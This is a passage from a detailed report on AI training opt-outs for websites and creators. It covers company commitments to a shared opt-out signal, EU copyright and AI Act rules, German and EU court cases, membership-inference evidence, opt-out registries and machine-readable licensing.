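OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support for the shared opt-out "in the coming months" and keeps the company's existing crawler controls in force. The promise covers "foundational generative AI training", a phrase OpenAI does not define. TechRadar notes that this sounds narrower than the IETF definition, which covers any change to a generative model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. Sasson found no rule for which setting applies when a site's GPTBot group conflicts with its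 shared training opt-out.

Google plans to start applying the opt-out in early 2027, according to its crawler documentation. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that if a site opts out and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will act "as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended". That older control covers both the training of Gemini models and grounding for answers in Gemini Apps. If such a site opts out of training, Google will therefore also stop using it to ground those answers. Explicitly allowing Google-Extended would restore the site's eligibility, but Google documents no way to allow grounding while refusing training.

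*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft will begin honouring the shared training opt-out on 1 February 2027, along with a separate grounding preference for individual pages. A site can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite it. It can also let Copilot use a page but keep that page out of the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

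Some sites already limit Microsoft's AI use with two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, writes that Microsoft will retire them on 1 February 2027, but Schwartz and Sasson report that Microsoft's timeline gives 1 March. The new preferences take effect in February. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on the rest of the site, so an owner who converts a few pages early could remove the protection from all the others. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can use a temporary grounding setting, which expires on 30 September 2027.

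Meta has not committed itself, though its spokesperson Andy Stone called the signal "an important step". Around the same time, according to TechRadar, Meta was rewriting its commercial terms to let it crawl the sites that businesses connect to their Meta accounts. After critics objected, Meta removed training from the listed uses, but did not expressly rule it out, and postponed the terms to 20 November.

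### Objections and replies

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and people submit more than a thousand a year. Alex Springer, technical lead of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called the companies' joint endorsement "the antithesis" of the standards process, because they backed the draft before the working group had reviewed it. Google replies that it will keep refining the proposal through the IETF. Cooper expects the draft's status to matter little in practice. If the four companies deploy it and site owners edit their files to match, it could become the de facto standard whatever the working group decides. The draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley revises it.

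Springer also objects that training remains allowed unless a publisher refuses. In Kelley's scheme, silence means that the owner has expressed no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on how developers should treat an unknown preference. In practice, developers train on pages whose owners have said nothing, so Springer is right about the effect. A different default would have to come from law or the companies' own policies, since the IETF's charter rules out enforcement.

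Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which represents online publishers, called the proposal "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to avoid text bought from third-party scrapers or taken from Common Crawl. A developer could still apply the owner's preference to a copy from Common Crawl, because Kelley's draft concerns how someone uses a page and Common Crawl's archive includes robots.txt files. OpenAI already makes a similar promise for GPTBot rules, but has not yet published the details of how it will implement the shared training opt-out. Bannister still thinks publishers should use the opt-out as one more control among many.

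Abu-Fadel cites ScalePost, an AI visibility firm, which counted roughly a billion requests in 30 days from the four companies' crawlers to just over 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% were for the robots.txt file, but that is still about 1.5 million requests, or about a thousand a day for each property. This is plenty to keep up with changes, since a crawler needs the file only occasionally, not before every page.

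The omission of search and grounding is the most serious limit. Cooper observes that Google and Microsoft, which together hold almost the whole search market, could have supported a simple way to allow search but refuse training, using the definition the working group had already drafted. Google replies that discussion of the other categories continues. Publishers increasingly care about what happens when an assistant answers a question, which Kelley's draft does not address.

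### Search and training at Google

Google's crawlers collect pages for its search index and for AI in the same visit. Google-Extended is only a name in robots.txt that tells Google how it may use pages it has already collected (Rijo, *Explaining Google-Extended*, 2026). It does not cover AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. A site owner could avoid all these uses by blocking Google's search crawler, but would also lose ordinary search traffic. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which software wrote from the discussion, reports that participants in the working group's March 2026 session worried that a search engine could make consent to AI training a condition of being indexed.

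In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers remove their content from AI search features, to credit sources in AI answers with links, and to fine-tune AI models on publishers' content only with their consent, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. Google responded by adding an AI opt-out switch to Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. The first version covered whole domains. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt out toggle* gives 3 March 2027 as the CMA's deadline for controls on individual pages.

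The order applies in the UK, but Google made the switch available to all websites worldwide on 31 August 2026, according to Relevant Audience's *Google's AI opt-out control is now live on every site* (2026). The switch does not affect training. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* notes that Google sends owners who want to limit training to Google-Extended, and that it may still use their pages to help its search systems understand language. The controls combine as follows:

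| Control | Gemini training | Answers in Gemini Apps | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow Google-Extended | Refused | Refused | No effect | No effect |
| Shared training opt-out, from 2027, with no Google-Extended rule | Refused | Refused | No effect | No effect |
| Search Console switch | No effect | No effect | Refused | No effect |

A publisher can therefore refuse Gemini training and stay in AI Overviews, but cannot refuse it and stay in Gemini Apps.

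Sites that opt out of AI Overviews also lose visits from Google's AI features, though Google says the switch does not affect ordinary rankings. When the switch appeared, Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, reported that Google did not provide the click data owners would need to weigh the decision. Google had added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console's reports as of 2 December, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*.

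## The European Union's legal right to opt out

Robots.txt rules and the shared training opt-out depend on promises that companies can withdraw. In the European Union, an opt-out can also have legal force through a copyright directive, the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice.

### From a request to a duty

The text and data mining exception is in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. Both companies and researchers can use it, but only for works they can lawfully access. Under Article 4(3), which W3C (2025) reproduces, the exception applies only if rightholders have not reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online.

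If the retired teacher has validly reserved her rights, she can sue a developer that copies her plum-tree essay for mining without her permission. Rightsholders cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research, as heise online's *AI Training* notes. Article 4 also does not cover personal data, which the GDPR protects separately.

Copyright law applies country by country, so a developer that makes its copies in the United States can argue fair use there. Article 53 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, is meant to close that gap. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3). W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* adds that this duty applies wherever the provider trained the model. The statement about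 training location appears in the Act's preamble, not in Article 53 itself, so a court might give it less weight.

The teacher cannot sue under Article 53. The European Commission enforces it and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

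The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise not to get around paywalls when they crawl, to exclude known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output, to give rightholders a contact for complaints, and to follow robots.txt. According to *Copyright & AI* (de Champris, 2026), they must also respect other protocols that standards organisations have adopted, and widely used ones that have won general agreement in EU-level discussions.

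OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, so ByteDance, whose crawler ignored robots.txt in tests, had not promised to obey it. Article 53 still applies to companies that did not sign, but they have to find another way to show that they comply.

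### What counts as machine-readable

Neither law specifies which signals count as machine-readable. German courts have considered the question most closely, in the photographer Robert Kneschke's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets for AI research.

In 2021 LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its caption. The dataset it was building contains more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from scraping or downloading, but were written in ordinary language, not code.

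The Hamburg district court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception. The judges also suggested that a plain-language reservation might be machine-readable, since language models can now interpret such text. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) objects that the court did not consider what software was available in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph.

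The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and applied a stricter standard. It required a reservation that machines can interpret, not merely detect, according to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, and found that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's clause met this standard in 2021. LAION could therefore rely on the general mining exception as well as the research one. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in which a court seriously examined what a machine-readable reservation for AI is. The judgment is not final, because the case is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

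Rightholders can still argue that clauses written today are machine-readable, because the appeal judgment's finding concerned the technology of 2021 and current language models can interpret a sentence in a website's terms. The directive's preamble supports this argument by listing a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means. The wording of German law is stricter, since it accepts a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form, whereas the directive gives that form as an example.

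Few website owners would be affected. In the five countries that Lawenda surveyed, between 0.41% and 4.51% of opt-outs were plain-language statements with no machine-readable equivalent. He examined terms pages separately and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites refuse mining or AI training in their terms. However, a single clause on a stock agency's site can cover a very large number of photographs, and a photographer who sells through the agency does not control its robots.txt file.

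### The Commission's list of protocols

A crawler's operator also needs to know which machine-readable signals count as valid opt-outs. The IPTC has found at least ten mechanisms, and their use overlaps very little. Only 4% of the publishers' sites that block GPTBot also have a TDMRep file.

The Commission therefore plans to publish a list of accepted protocols, starting from those in a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. It extended its public consultation to 23 January 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols*. Workshops would then seek general agreement on the list, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The Commission would expect the code's signatories and other providers under the AI Act to respect the listed protocols, and would review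 the list at least every two years.

Participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. There was still no list on 2 September, when de Champris described the process. Without a list, robots.txt is the safest choice for a site owner, because it is the only protocol that the code's signatories have specifically promised to follow. The legal status of the shared training opt-out is less clear, because the IETF has not adopted it. The EU also plans a central registry of opt-outs.

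### The case against mandated protocols, and against opt-outs

De Champris opposes mandating any of the seven solutions that the Commission has explored. He writes for the blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. He mainly criticises TDMRep, which French publishers developed, and a Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) protocol that records a refusal in a file's metadata. He argues that a mix of unstandardised signals would raise developers' costs, and that metadata is unreliable because people can alter it, software often strips it and it cannot prove who owns the work. He would leave the matter to international standards bodies such as the IETF. He also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of its workshops.

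His objection to metadata is sound. TDMRep would also struggle to pass the code's test of wide adoption, because few sites use it. But its low adoption may partly be due to the lack of a mandate, since publishers have little reason to adopt a protocol that developers ignore. The IETF is a slow alternative and has already missed two deadlines.

A broader question is whether rightholders should have to opt out at all. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a Lisbon Council study that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out because of transaction costs, arguing that if a developer needed permission for every text, each of millions of owners would have a veto. Biga estimates that a mining exception without any opt-out would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and that the opt-out preserves €942 billion of this compared with an opt-in rule. These figures depend on the assumption that an opt-in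 rule would slow AI development substantially, so they are not evidence that it would. Biga also thinks the opt-out needs standardised signals and clear criteria for validity, which is close to what the Commission's list is supposed to provide.

Rightholders reply that an opt-out puts the work on people who never asked for their texts to be used. A 2026 report by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee calls current opt-outs impractical and incomplete, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*. The committee's proposals would require providers to disclose which copyrighted works they used. If a provider failed to do so, a court would presume infringement unless the provider, which holds the records, proved otherwise.

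Some lawyers go further and argue that parts of AI development fall outside the exception, so developers need a licence even when nobody has opted out. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) takes this position. The Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and artists' associations, commissioned a German legal opinion from Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober that also supports rightholders. According to Pinsent Masons, they argue that training makes copies of works inside the model as well as in the dataset. By contrast, Euroconsumers (2026) reports that an Italian law of September 2025 expressly applies the existing mining exceptions, with their conditions, to generative AI.

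### What the courts have said about training and outputs

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on AI training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the court's first case on generative AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

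In July 2023, one of Like Company's Hungarian news portals reported that a singer known as Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that someone later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article, and Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned. Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, which gives news publishers control over some online uses of their publications and is separate from copyright. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

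The Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the training questions. He considered them hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he still took the view that the mining exception generally permits the use of protected works to train language models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) warns that some of his views on hypothetical questions are provisional.

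The opinion is more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. Facts remain free to use. But a chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around an effective barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or it has not taken credible measures against them. Rijo adds that the Advocate General rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly consent, but doubted that the dolphin summary was infringing.

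Academics have criticised the case from different sides. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. Bonadio (2026), in the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that a model stores statistical patterns rather than copies, and that Article 4 would permit the training anyway wherever there is no valid opt-out. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), from a group of scholars who take no money from interested parties, urged the judges to be cautious.

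*GEMA v OpenAI* has reached a judgment, although it is not final. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour. The court divided the process into three phases, which Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* sets out:

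| Phase | What happens | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer collects and converts texts for training | The mining exception can apply |
| 2 | Training leaves the lyrics memorised in the model | A reproduction outside the exception, because it serves no mining purpose |
| 3 | The chatbot prints the lyrics | A further reproduction, which also communicates the lyrics to the public |

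GEMA therefore did not need a valid opt-out to win on the second and third phases. The Munich court's reasoning protects rightholders whose text a model can recite, even if they never reserved their rights, but the reservation still matters when a text has only shifted the weights a little. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that the exception covers training as long as the model does not memorise the works.

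The finding on memorisation is the most disputed part. Freshfields, a law firm, calls it a short cut, because the judges did not hear technical experts and instead inferred from the outputs that the lyrics were stored in the model. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it disagreed with the ruling, which it said concerned "a limited set of lyrics". The company appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

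The same Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, Suno may no longer copy certain songs or use them for training without consent. The dispute covered six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". This judgment was not final either.

### How anyone could detect a breach

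Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles, and most rightholders would have the same difficulty. Their one official source of evidence under the AI Act is the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that Article 53 requires providers to publish. On the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the top 10% of crawled domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. The teacher's blog would almost certainly fall below that cut, so even a complete summary would not show whether her essay was used.

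A model's output can provide better evidence. In the Suno case, according to Conventus Law, the court accepted a single output per song as proof that the model contained it. If the output reproduced the melody, and neither chance nor a leading prompt could explain the match, the music must have come from the model. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, but the court held that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model. This method works for famous songs, which appear in the training data many times. It shows that the model learned the work, which is enough under the Munich reasoning on memorisation. It does not show whether the developer copied the work from a site that had opted out, so it cannot prove that the developer ignored a reservation.

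When a model cannot recite a text, researchers use a statistical method called a membership test to assess whether the model was trained on it. They calculate the model's average penalty, −log p, over the text's tokens. Training lowers the penalty on texts in the corpus, so an unusually low average suggests that the text was among them. But predictable writing also has a low average penalty, even if the model was not trained on it.

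Researchers measure these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be in the corpus than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a more powerful method, which trains many comparison models with and without the text, but it still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

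Suppose a lawsuit relied on a weak test that, in this hypothetical example, flags 10% of the texts a developer used for training and 5% of those it did not. Among 1,000 essays, half of them used, the test would flag 50 correctly and 25 wrongly. A third of the accusations would be false, and the test would miss 450 of the 500 essays the developer used.

In a real dispute, nobody knows the 5% false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring it requires an otherwise identical model trained without the disputed text, which an outsider cannot build. The paper suggests planting a random string instead. The teacher could generate 1,000 random codes, publish one in her essay and keep the other 999 secret. If the model had never seen the essay, the published code would have a 1 in 1,000 chance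 of receiving the lowest penalty. This gives an exact false-alarm rate without a second model.

The tester still needs the model's probabilities, which commercial chatbots rarely provide in full, and the model must have learned the code. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Even when long sentences were each repeated 1,000 times in a book, the tests reached an AUC of only about 0.75.

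## Opt-out registries for artists and authors

Robots.txt works for people who control the site where their work appears, but many artists do not. Suppose an illustrator drew a plum branch for the retired teacher's essay. The drawing is on the teacher's blog, on Pinterest, in a gardening forum and in the online shop of a company that prints it on tea towels. The illustrator cannot edit robots.txt on any of these sites, and a rule on her own website would protect only the copy there.

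One registry entry could cover every copy of the drawing, provided that software can recognise the copies and developers look them up before training.

### How image owners have refused so far

Without a registry, image owners refuse in whatever way they can. Lee and colleagues looked for these refusals in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links. They took subsets of 12.8 million and 128 million links and kept the images with English captions that they could still download. In the smaller subset, about a quarter of the links with English captions no longer led to an image. Some owners may have removed their pictures on purpose, the surest way to refuse a collection made of links, but the study could not count these removals.

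The researchers searched captions, text inside the images and the metadata that cameras and editing software store in image files. About 2.55% of the images had a copyright notice in at least one of these, which suggests that about 122 million images in the whole collection have one. Most notices were in the metadata, and few images had one in more than one place. A developer who searched only the captions would have found about one in twelve of the images with notices.

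Watermarks were more common and harder to find. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, which suggests that 9% to 13% of the whole collection has them. One detector caught 96% of the watermarks in a standard test but only 52% of those in the CommonPool sample, where 57% of the images it flagged had no watermark. Detectors tended to mistake any text in a picture for a watermark. The watermark scores supplied with LAION-5B, the dataset in the Kneschke case, also caught only about half.

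For terms of service and robots.txt, the researchers examined the 50 domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from services whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from services whose terms also mention AI. Nearly half came from hosting companies or content delivery networks, which store files for other websites. Nobody can tell what an illustrator wants from the terms of Amazon's storage service, and CommonPool does not record the page where each picture appeared, so nobody can look up that page's terms. Of the 1.13 million images covered by the robots.txt files the study read, 48% were on servers that bar GPTBot completely. This did not prevent downloads, because the usual download tool does not identify itself as GPTBot.

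These figures do not measure opposition to AI training, because a copyright notice claims ownership without mentioning AI, and platforms, not image owners, write their terms of use. But the makers of CommonPool filtered very little, so all of these images stayed in the collection, including those whose owners did object.

### Recognising a copy

A registry can match a picture by its web address, by a fingerprint of the file or by similarity. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from every byte of the file, so changing one byte produces a completely different code. Similarity matching uses a code calculated from what the picture looks like.

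| Copy of the plum drawing | Address | File fingerprint | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registered file on the teacher's blog | Found | Found | Found |
| The same file on the tea-towel shop's site | Missed | Found | Found |
| A half-size version in the forum | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A crop showing one blossom | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |

To compute a simple similarity code, a program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It then compares each square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the neighbour is brighter and 0 if it is not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits. A half-size copy shrinks to almost the same grid, so its code differs from the original's in only a few digits, while the codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 32.

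The registry has to choose how many differences between two codes still count as a match. Suppose it holds a million works, a developer checks 12.8 billion images against it, and the codes of unrelated pictures are as random as coin tosses. If the registry allows up to 6 differences, chance alone produces about 58,000 false matches, which is negligible in a collection of that size. If it allows 10, to catch more heavily edited copies, chance produces about 128 million, or 1% of the collection. The codes of real pictures are less random, because many pictures share features such as a bright sky above dark ground, so a real registry would need longer codes or a second check.

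### Spawning's Do Not Train registry

Spawning, a start-up, built the best-known registry for artists. It began with Have I Been Trained, a search tool for the images in LAION-5B. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that artists needed the tool because nobody can see which pictures a list of links includes without following the links. An artist who found her work could add it to the Do Not Train registry, which Spawning offered to developers.

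Stability AI announced in December 2022 that it would respect these opt-outs when it trained its image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, also supported the registry. By March 2023 Spawning had reported more than 80 million opted-out images, equal to about 1.4% of LAION-5B. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024 without publishing its training images, so artists could not check whether it had left theirs out.

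In *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION*, Spawning argues that developers should check for opt-outs when they train, not only when they crawl. An artist who registers today could then keep an old link out of a model trained next year.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's trade association, reports that the registry suffered downtime and slow lookups, did not verify who owned a work, and relied on people to enter web addresses or images by hand. It concludes that the registry had no practical advantage over robots.txt. That is true for an artist who shows her work only on her own site, but the illustrator's drawing is on four sites whose robots.txt files she cannot edit. The lack of ownership checks matters more, since anyone could have registered someone else's pictures.

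The registry may no longer be usable. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in a catalogue of data-licensing initiatives, described the registry's public site as under maintenance in April 2026.

### OpenAI's Media Manager

OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, on 7 May 2024. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, reported that it would let creators claim their works and specify whether OpenAI could train on them, and that OpenAI planned to release it by 2025. The tool was supposed to identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources. Because it would have recognised the work itself, the illustrator could have refused training once for all four sites, though only for OpenAI's models.

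OpenAI missed its deadline for an opt-out tool and appears never to have released it. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), the company last mentioned the tool in August 2024, when a spokesperson said it was still in development. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority." Artists could still use a form to opt out images, which People Matters, citing TechCrunch, calls cumbersome, but there was no equivalent for audio or video.

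### The EU's plans for a registry

The European Commission is considering a public registry, which would not depend on one start-up or one developer. It commissioned a feasibility study in April 2025, when the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) was planning a Copyright Knowledge Centre. Slides by Temmink (2025) list helping to combine opt-outs, possibly in a federated database, as one of the centre's tasks.

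The Commission published its study in July 2026. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found a registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that would handle registrations.

The registry would use the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that combines several codes for each work, including one for the exact file and others for its content. The illustrator's software would calculate the code on her own computer, create a record and add her refusal. A developer would calculate the code for each file it had collected and look it up. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* says the code can still identify a work after compression, cropping or a change of format. If the illustrator later changed her preference, the change would apply to every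 copy identifiable by the code.

Registration would be voluntary. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the registry as a complementary tool that must respect the Berne Convention, the treaty under which copyright exists without registration. An unregistered work would therefore keep its protection, and its owner could still opt out of AI training in other ways.

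The technology already works on a modest scale. CommonsDB, a Commission-funded pilot, holds more than 6.6 million ISCC records (Keller and Posth, 2026, *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*). An ordinary Mac mini can store and search the 6.5 million records CommonsDB held in September (McCarthy, 2026, *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*). But CommonsDB covers works that are out of copyright or openly licensed, and its records came from five cultural institutions and organisations. An opt-out registry would have to accept claims from millions of individuals, and some of those claims would be mistaken or false. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* notes that the proposed EU registry would not decide who owns a work.

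Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports an EU registry together with an agreed opt-out standard. STM, an association of academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would leave open whether AI companies comply. STM is right that a registry cannot make developers look up a work. But EU law already requires them to respect valid reservations, and a central list would make it harder for a developer to argue that it could not find one.

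On 14 September 2026, at the CommonsDB conference, a Commission official announced a pilot with the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). The Commission also ran a consultation on copyright and AI until 3 November. It has not decided to build a full registry, so an illustrator still has no EU list where she can enter a drawing.

### A registry that companies must check

California already has a registry with legal force, although it covers personal data, not creative works. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets residents send one request to every registered data broker (a business that collects and sells personal information it did not get directly from the people concerned). Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the list at least every 45 days, delete the data of anyone they can match, and delete it again if they re-collect it.

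DROP matches people by hashes of details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Hashing works better for these details than for pictures because brokers first convert each one to a standard form. If a detail matches several people, the broker may keep the data but cannot sell it, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) from CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency. Users can look up what each broker reports having done, which no AI opt-out registry offers.

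CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) lists more than 550,000 sign-ups by early October, up from 325,000 in July, and more than 650 brokers. At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of these people, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. The deletion figures come from the brokers' own reports, but the agency does enforce the law. According to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*, a Virginia broker that registered late agreed to pay $36,400 and to honour DROP requests.

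DROP does little about model training, though it can reduce one source of training data because some brokers sell to AI developers. Brokers may keep publicly available information, such as public records, and anything a person gave them directly. The platform sends requests to brokers, not to the companies that have already bought their data, and it cannot change a trained model. A chatbot company is not a broker merely because it collects its own users' messages. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) explains that brokers must disclose whether they sold data to, or shared it with, developers of generative AI in the past year, and that they face a $200 fine for each day that incorrect information stays in the registry.

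### Can individuals manage their own opt-outs?

Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, which certifies AI models trained with consent, argues that opt-outs cannot work for individuals. In Hutiri and colleagues' summary of his practical objections, a creator cannot find every copy of her work or opt out of every AI system, and would have to keep up with new systems and tools. He also doubts that people would use a better tool, and told TechCrunch that "most creators will never even hear about [Media Manager], let alone use it".

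A shared registry with similarity matching would remove much of the practical objection, since one entry could cover most copies of a work and every developer that checks the list. But it would not get people to sign up. DROP is a useful test because it is free, takes less than ten minutes and binds more than 650 companies, yet only about 1.4% of California's 39 million residents had joined nine months after it opened. Some residents who hadn't joined may not mind what brokers do, and professional artists have more reason to act than the average resident. Even so, the figure supports Newton-Rex's prediction. An opt-out registry would mostly protect people who already follow the issue.

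Lee and colleagues recommend opt-in, which would also protect people who never sign up. The UK government dropped a plan for an opt-out exception over concern about the burden on creators. The plan could have included a "do not train" registry, according to Pinsent Masons. Biga objects to opt-in because of the cost of asking millions of owners. This objection applies most strongly to people like the illustrator, whose single drawing is worth less to a developer than the time needed to find her.

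Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking for artists' permission when someone uses a model. A musician might allow fans to make private remixes but forbid advertisements. When a user asked for a song in her style, software would compare the request with her conditions and allow or refuse it. Artists who had set no conditions would count as having refused. This gives creators finer control than a yes or no to training, and it could cover style, which copyright usually doesn't protect. Sony owns one of the largest music catalogues, and the proposal suits famous musicians better than unknown illustrators. Users don't ask for pictures in the style of an illustrator they have never heard of, so her conditions would never apply, even if the model had learned from her drawings.

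Collective consent might help an illustrator more than having to register on her own. Hutiri and colleagues cite research recommending that representatives manage opt-outs for creative professionals, and the Commission's plan would let collecting societies, which already license works for their members, submit registrations. A society could register thousands of illustrators at once, including those who had never heard of the registry. But it would also be deciding for members who might prefer to let developers use their work, and illustrators who belong to no society would still have to register themselves.

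## Really Simple Licensing and pay-per-crawl

Robots.txt rules and registry entries can only allow or refuse a use. A machine-readable licence can also set conditions, such as a price, a credit to the author or a limit to non-commercial users. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a common format for such licences. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and the delivery network Fastly were among its first supporters in September 2025, according to the RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025). RSL's backers published version 1.0 through their own committee on 10 December. It is not an IETF or W3C standard, although they call it an official industry standard.

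### What a licence file contains

The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) uses XML, a format that labels each piece of information with a tag. The retired teacher could let search engines list her essays for free and charge developers who want them for training:

```
<content url="/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search</permits>
    <payment type="free"/>
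  </license>
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

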